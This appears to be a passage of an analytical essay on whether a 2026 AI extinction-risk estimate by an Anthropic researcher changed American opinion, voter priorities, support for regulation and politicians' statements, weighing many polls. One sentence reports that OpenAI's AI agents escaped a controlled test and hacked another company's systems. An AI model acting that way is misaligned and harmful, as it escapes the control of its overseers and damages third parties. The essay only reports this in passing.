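Many people treated Hubinger's post as a communications blunder or fear marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Others objected that the figure made a guess look like an expert estimate. The public was less suspicious. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a Politico poll in which about half of Americans thought AI leaders were sincere when they gave such warnings, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

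Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the top US AI companies to cooperate on slowing development. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the essay. The public was also still learning about a summer incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. On September 16, The Express Tribune reported that the agents had probed Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for weaknesses two months before a major hack.

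### Earlier warnings that spread less

Researchers had given similar warnings for years. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compares Coxon's resignation with several earlier ones.

| Warning | Probability given | Views on X |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google, May 2023 | 10–20% | No comparable post |
| Jan Leike leaves OpenAI, May 2024 | None | 6.1 million |
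| Mrinank Sharma leaves Anthropic, February 2026 | None | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic, September 2026 | None in his post, above 10% in Hubinger's | More than 110 million |

Leike and Sharma gave no number and reached far fewer people, but that doesn't show that the number made the difference. The 110 million views were of Coxon's post, which had no number either. Hubinger's support probably sent many readers to it, but they may have come because of his percentage, his senior position or his remark about having no plan.

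Similar earlier estimates, including up to 20% from Hinton and Musk and 25% from Amodei, had attracted much less attention, so a probability from a famous person is not enough to alarm the public.

Lichtenberg thinks the public was more ready to listen in 2026 because many people had already turned against the AI industry. Opinion on data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI, had moved from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March. By September, 77% of respondents in one survey were worried about higher electricity rates. People angry about their power bills may be more willing to believe that AI companies are reckless in other ways.

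He also considers an availability cascade, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that seems more plausible the more often people hear it. An algorithm or an early share may make a post visible enough that people start repeating it because others are. This can happen whether or not a warning is true. If this happened here, Coxon's post spread much further than Sharma's partly by luck, and its reach is little evidence of which words people found persuasive.

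### Whether people became more worried

A poll can show that concern rose after September 8 only if the pollster had asked the same question before that date. YouGov has repeated a question about human extinction since 2023. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) covers a question that Reuters/Ipsos has asked since March 2026, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeats one from March.

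The Economist/YouGov poll in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) also points to an increase in concern, but that increase could have begun before September 8. Other polls, such as the Politico poll and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), provide only one reading. The AP-NORC poll and the poll described in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) both include a question about whether AI is developing too fast, but different organizations ran them.

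| Pollster | Fieldwork | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | April 2023 | How concerned people are that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| YouGov | November 27–December 3, 2024 | Same | 36% |
| YouGov | March 2025 | Same | 37% |
| YouGov | June 27–30, 2025 | Same | 43% |
| Economist/YouGov | Published May 2026 | Pace of AI development | 71% too fast |
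| Reuters/Ipsos | August 2026 | AI's impact on society | 36% negative |
| YouGov | 2026, before or after September 8 unclear | Concern about AI ending the human race | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |
| Politico/Public First | September 13–15, 2026 | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| Reuters/Ipsos | September 17–20, 2026 | Same as in August | 39% negative |
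| CBS News | Published September 18, 2026 | Worry that AI will act on its own to harm people | Most worry |
| Economist/YouGov | September 18–21, 2026 | Seriousness of AI's risks | "Very serious" to 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans |
| Quinnipiac | Published September 30, 2026 | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Quinnipiac | Published September 30, 2026 | More harm or more good in daily life | 53% more harm, "little changed" since March |
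| AP-NORC | Published October 8, 2026 | Pace of AI development | 64% too fast |

(Apart from the words in quotation marks, the questions are paraphrases.)

The cleanest comparison comes from Reuters/Ipsos, because its two polls were a month apart with Coxon's post between them. The share who said AI was having a negative impact rose by three points. Each poll has a margin of error of about three points, so the margin for the difference between them is about four, assuming the August poll was as large as the September one. The true change could therefore range from a fall of one point to a rise of seven. Answers to Quinnipiac's question about harm in daily life also barely changed, although its two polls were six months apart.

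Both questions were about AI in general, so a person who already thought AI was bad for society because of job losses could have become terrified of extinction in September and still given the same answer.

YouGov asks about extinction, but its results are harder to date. Concern fell from 46% in 2023 to 36% in late 2024, a figure reported by MarketingProfs. YouGov (2025) found that it then rose six points between March and June 2025, more than a year before Hubinger's post. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while concern among conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

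It would be strange for Hubinger's number to have caused the rise among liberals and had no effect on conservatives, who could read the same post. But opinions on AI had probably started to divide along political lines earlier. In early 2026, YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race and found 46% of Democrats concerned, versus 37% of Republicans. That survey used different wording and grouped people by party rather than ideology, so the size of its gap can't be compared with the later one, but it does show that a gap existed before September.

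Quinnipiac and YouGov asked different questions, so the gap between Quinnipiac's 73% and YouGov's 43% doesn't necessarily show an increase in concern. Quinnipiac asked about AI that "could potentially threaten" human survival, and YouGov about the possibility that AI "will cause" the end of the human race, which is a stronger claim. Smaller differences between polls seem to matter less. When YouGov asked its question in two polls in April 2023, 46% were concerned in both, though only one group had just read a question that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity".

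Politico's poll measured something closer to perceived likelihood than to worry. It found that 17% of respondents thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, while 20% saw a "significant" risk and 26% a "moderate" one. These results do not support the idea that people adopted Hubinger's 10% estimate, because nobody who put the risk at 10% would call it almost certain. Some who chose "almost certain" may have meant only that AI will be powerful enough to destroy humanity. Someone who adopted the 10% estimate could reasonably have chosen "moderate" or "significant". To test for anchoring, a pollster would have needed to ask for a percentage, preferably before and after September 8.

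### Whether AI became a leading issue

The US midterm elections took place on November 3, eight weeks after Coxon's post, and pollsters repeatedly asked voters which issues mattered to them. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reported on October 8 that the economy came first. In a CNBC survey described in *Corruption Is Now the Top Voter Issue* (Political Wire, 2026), 36% of voters named government corruption as one of the most important issues, 34% named the cost of food, and 23% each named protecting democracy and the price of gas. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026), which reported a Gallup poll published on October 29, found that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war ranked highest.

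According to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), an AP-NORC survey put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI.

AI therefore did not become a leading issue, despite the attention in September, though more voters may have come to see it as a priority. In June, only 6% of voters in The Argument's poll named AI as one of their top two issues, and that share could have doubled without bringing AI near the top. None of the autumn polls repeated The Argument's question, so they can't show whether the share rose that much.

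The same EconoTimes article mentions a separate poll in which 72% opposed an AI data center in their community. People took a strong position on AI when it affected where they lived. But opposition to data centers has a lot to do with electricity prices and noise, and it was already high before Hubinger gave his estimate.

The election also gave voters little reason to choose a party because of AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a mid-September New York Times/Siena poll in which slightly more voters trusted Republicans than Democrats to handle AI. Yet Democrats are more worried about AI than Republicans. Voters who put extinction first still need a candidate who promises to act on it.

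### Whether support for rules increased

Most Americans wanted more AI regulation well before September. In a survey from March 31 to April 2, 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 48% thought AI should be much more regulated and another 27% somewhat more. After Hubinger's post, Quinnipiac found that 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. That figure is higher, but Quinnipiac asked about a specific rule, which people may have supported just as strongly in the spring.

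Comparing polls on slowing or pausing AI can be misleading when the questions differ. In April 2023, YouGov tested three wordings of a question about a six-month pause, and support ranged from 57% to 61%. In Politico's September 2026 poll, 48% favored a pause. YouGov asked about a limited pause on "some kinds of AI development", while Politico offered a choice between pausing because AI is already "good enough" and continuing because of the possible benefits. The lower figure is therefore not evidence that the most widely read extinction warning so far reduced support for a pause.

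September's polls also differ greatly from one another. Reuters/Ipsos found that 55% thought slowing AI development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 47% chose slowing down while another 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. The combined 77% is 29 points higher than the share who wanted a pause in Politico's poll. These differences are much larger than the three-point rise that Reuters/Ipsos measured between August and September.

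Polls on the pace of AI development also show no sign of a surge in concern. The share who said AI was moving too fast was 71% in the May poll and 64% in AP-NORC's October poll, a difference that could easily come from the questions and samples.

The polls provide even less evidence about action. Respondents said they wanted safety rules, but none of the polls measured whether they called a representative, donated or changed their vote. View counts on X are a poor measure of action too, because one person can view a post several times and reading a warning takes little effort.

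### What politicians said

Politicians responded quickly. Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour member of parliament proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models. Lichtenberg notes that none of the earlier resignations had produced an immediate response from both US parties.

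A week later, the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen said that "we need to pump the brakes" until there were rules to prevent grave harm. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quotes him asking for mandatory safeguards and a comprehensive testing regime. Neither his remark nor Cruz's mentions or depends on Hubinger's 10% estimate, though both may have cited it elsewhere.

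Senator Bernie Sanders went furthest. He invited other senators to a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers", and he and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to the magazine Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems it treats as precursors because they have certain traits. These bans depend on a system's characteristics, so nobody would have to agree on a probability of extinction to apply them. The bill has not become law. It can't have been purely a response to Hubinger, because Lichtenberg's September 10 article describes Sanders as already working on legislation to pause AI development.

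President Donald Trump at first rejected the warnings, calling fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" on September 14, according to the Associated Press. His tone later softened. In October he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", and in early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. But on November 19, Bloomberg quoted him telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

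None of these remarks shows that a probability influenced Trump. In Politico's poll, 60% of people who voted for him in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk and 44% wanted a pause, so he may have noticed that many of his supporters were worried. The requests from AI companies to slow down and the approaching election could also have affected him.

### What the comparison can rule out

The effect of Hubinger's 10% estimate in September 2026 is hard to isolate. Many people who saw it probably also saw the words "kill all humans", and most had probably heard about the resignation too. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed news about major AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. Those calls could have worried people without any percentage, because companies rarely ask for limits on their own products. News about OpenAI's agents also gave people an actual event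 to fear, rather than a forecast like Hubinger's.

Public concern about AI was already rising before Hubinger's estimate went public. Concern about extinction had been growing in YouGov's polling since early 2025, and other worries about AI were growing too. In Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Gallup (2026) found an increase from 73% to 79% in a year on a similar question.

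A sharp turn in public opinion against AI is also unlikely. If Coxon and Hubinger had changed the minds of a fifth of the country about AI's effect on society, answers to the Reuters/Ipsos question should have shifted by much more than three points. Fear of extinction could have changed more, but no pollster is known to have measured it with the same question just before and just after September 8.

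Hubinger's estimate spread around the world, and millions of people heard it as a safety alarm. The strongest version of the draining claim, that people stop listening once they hear a percentage, therefore also looks wrong. But Hubinger might have frightened people even more without the percentage, and there is no way to test that.

As for the anchoring claim, the polls can't confirm or refute it, because they didn't ask for percentages.

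A pollster could have tested the effect of the percentage at little extra cost by leaving it out of Hubinger's statement for a random half of respondents, much as YouGov varied the wording of its 2023 question about a pause. By mid-September, such a test would have come too late for people who had already heard the figure, but 31% of respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos poll did not say they had followed the news about AI companies, and many of them may not have heard it.
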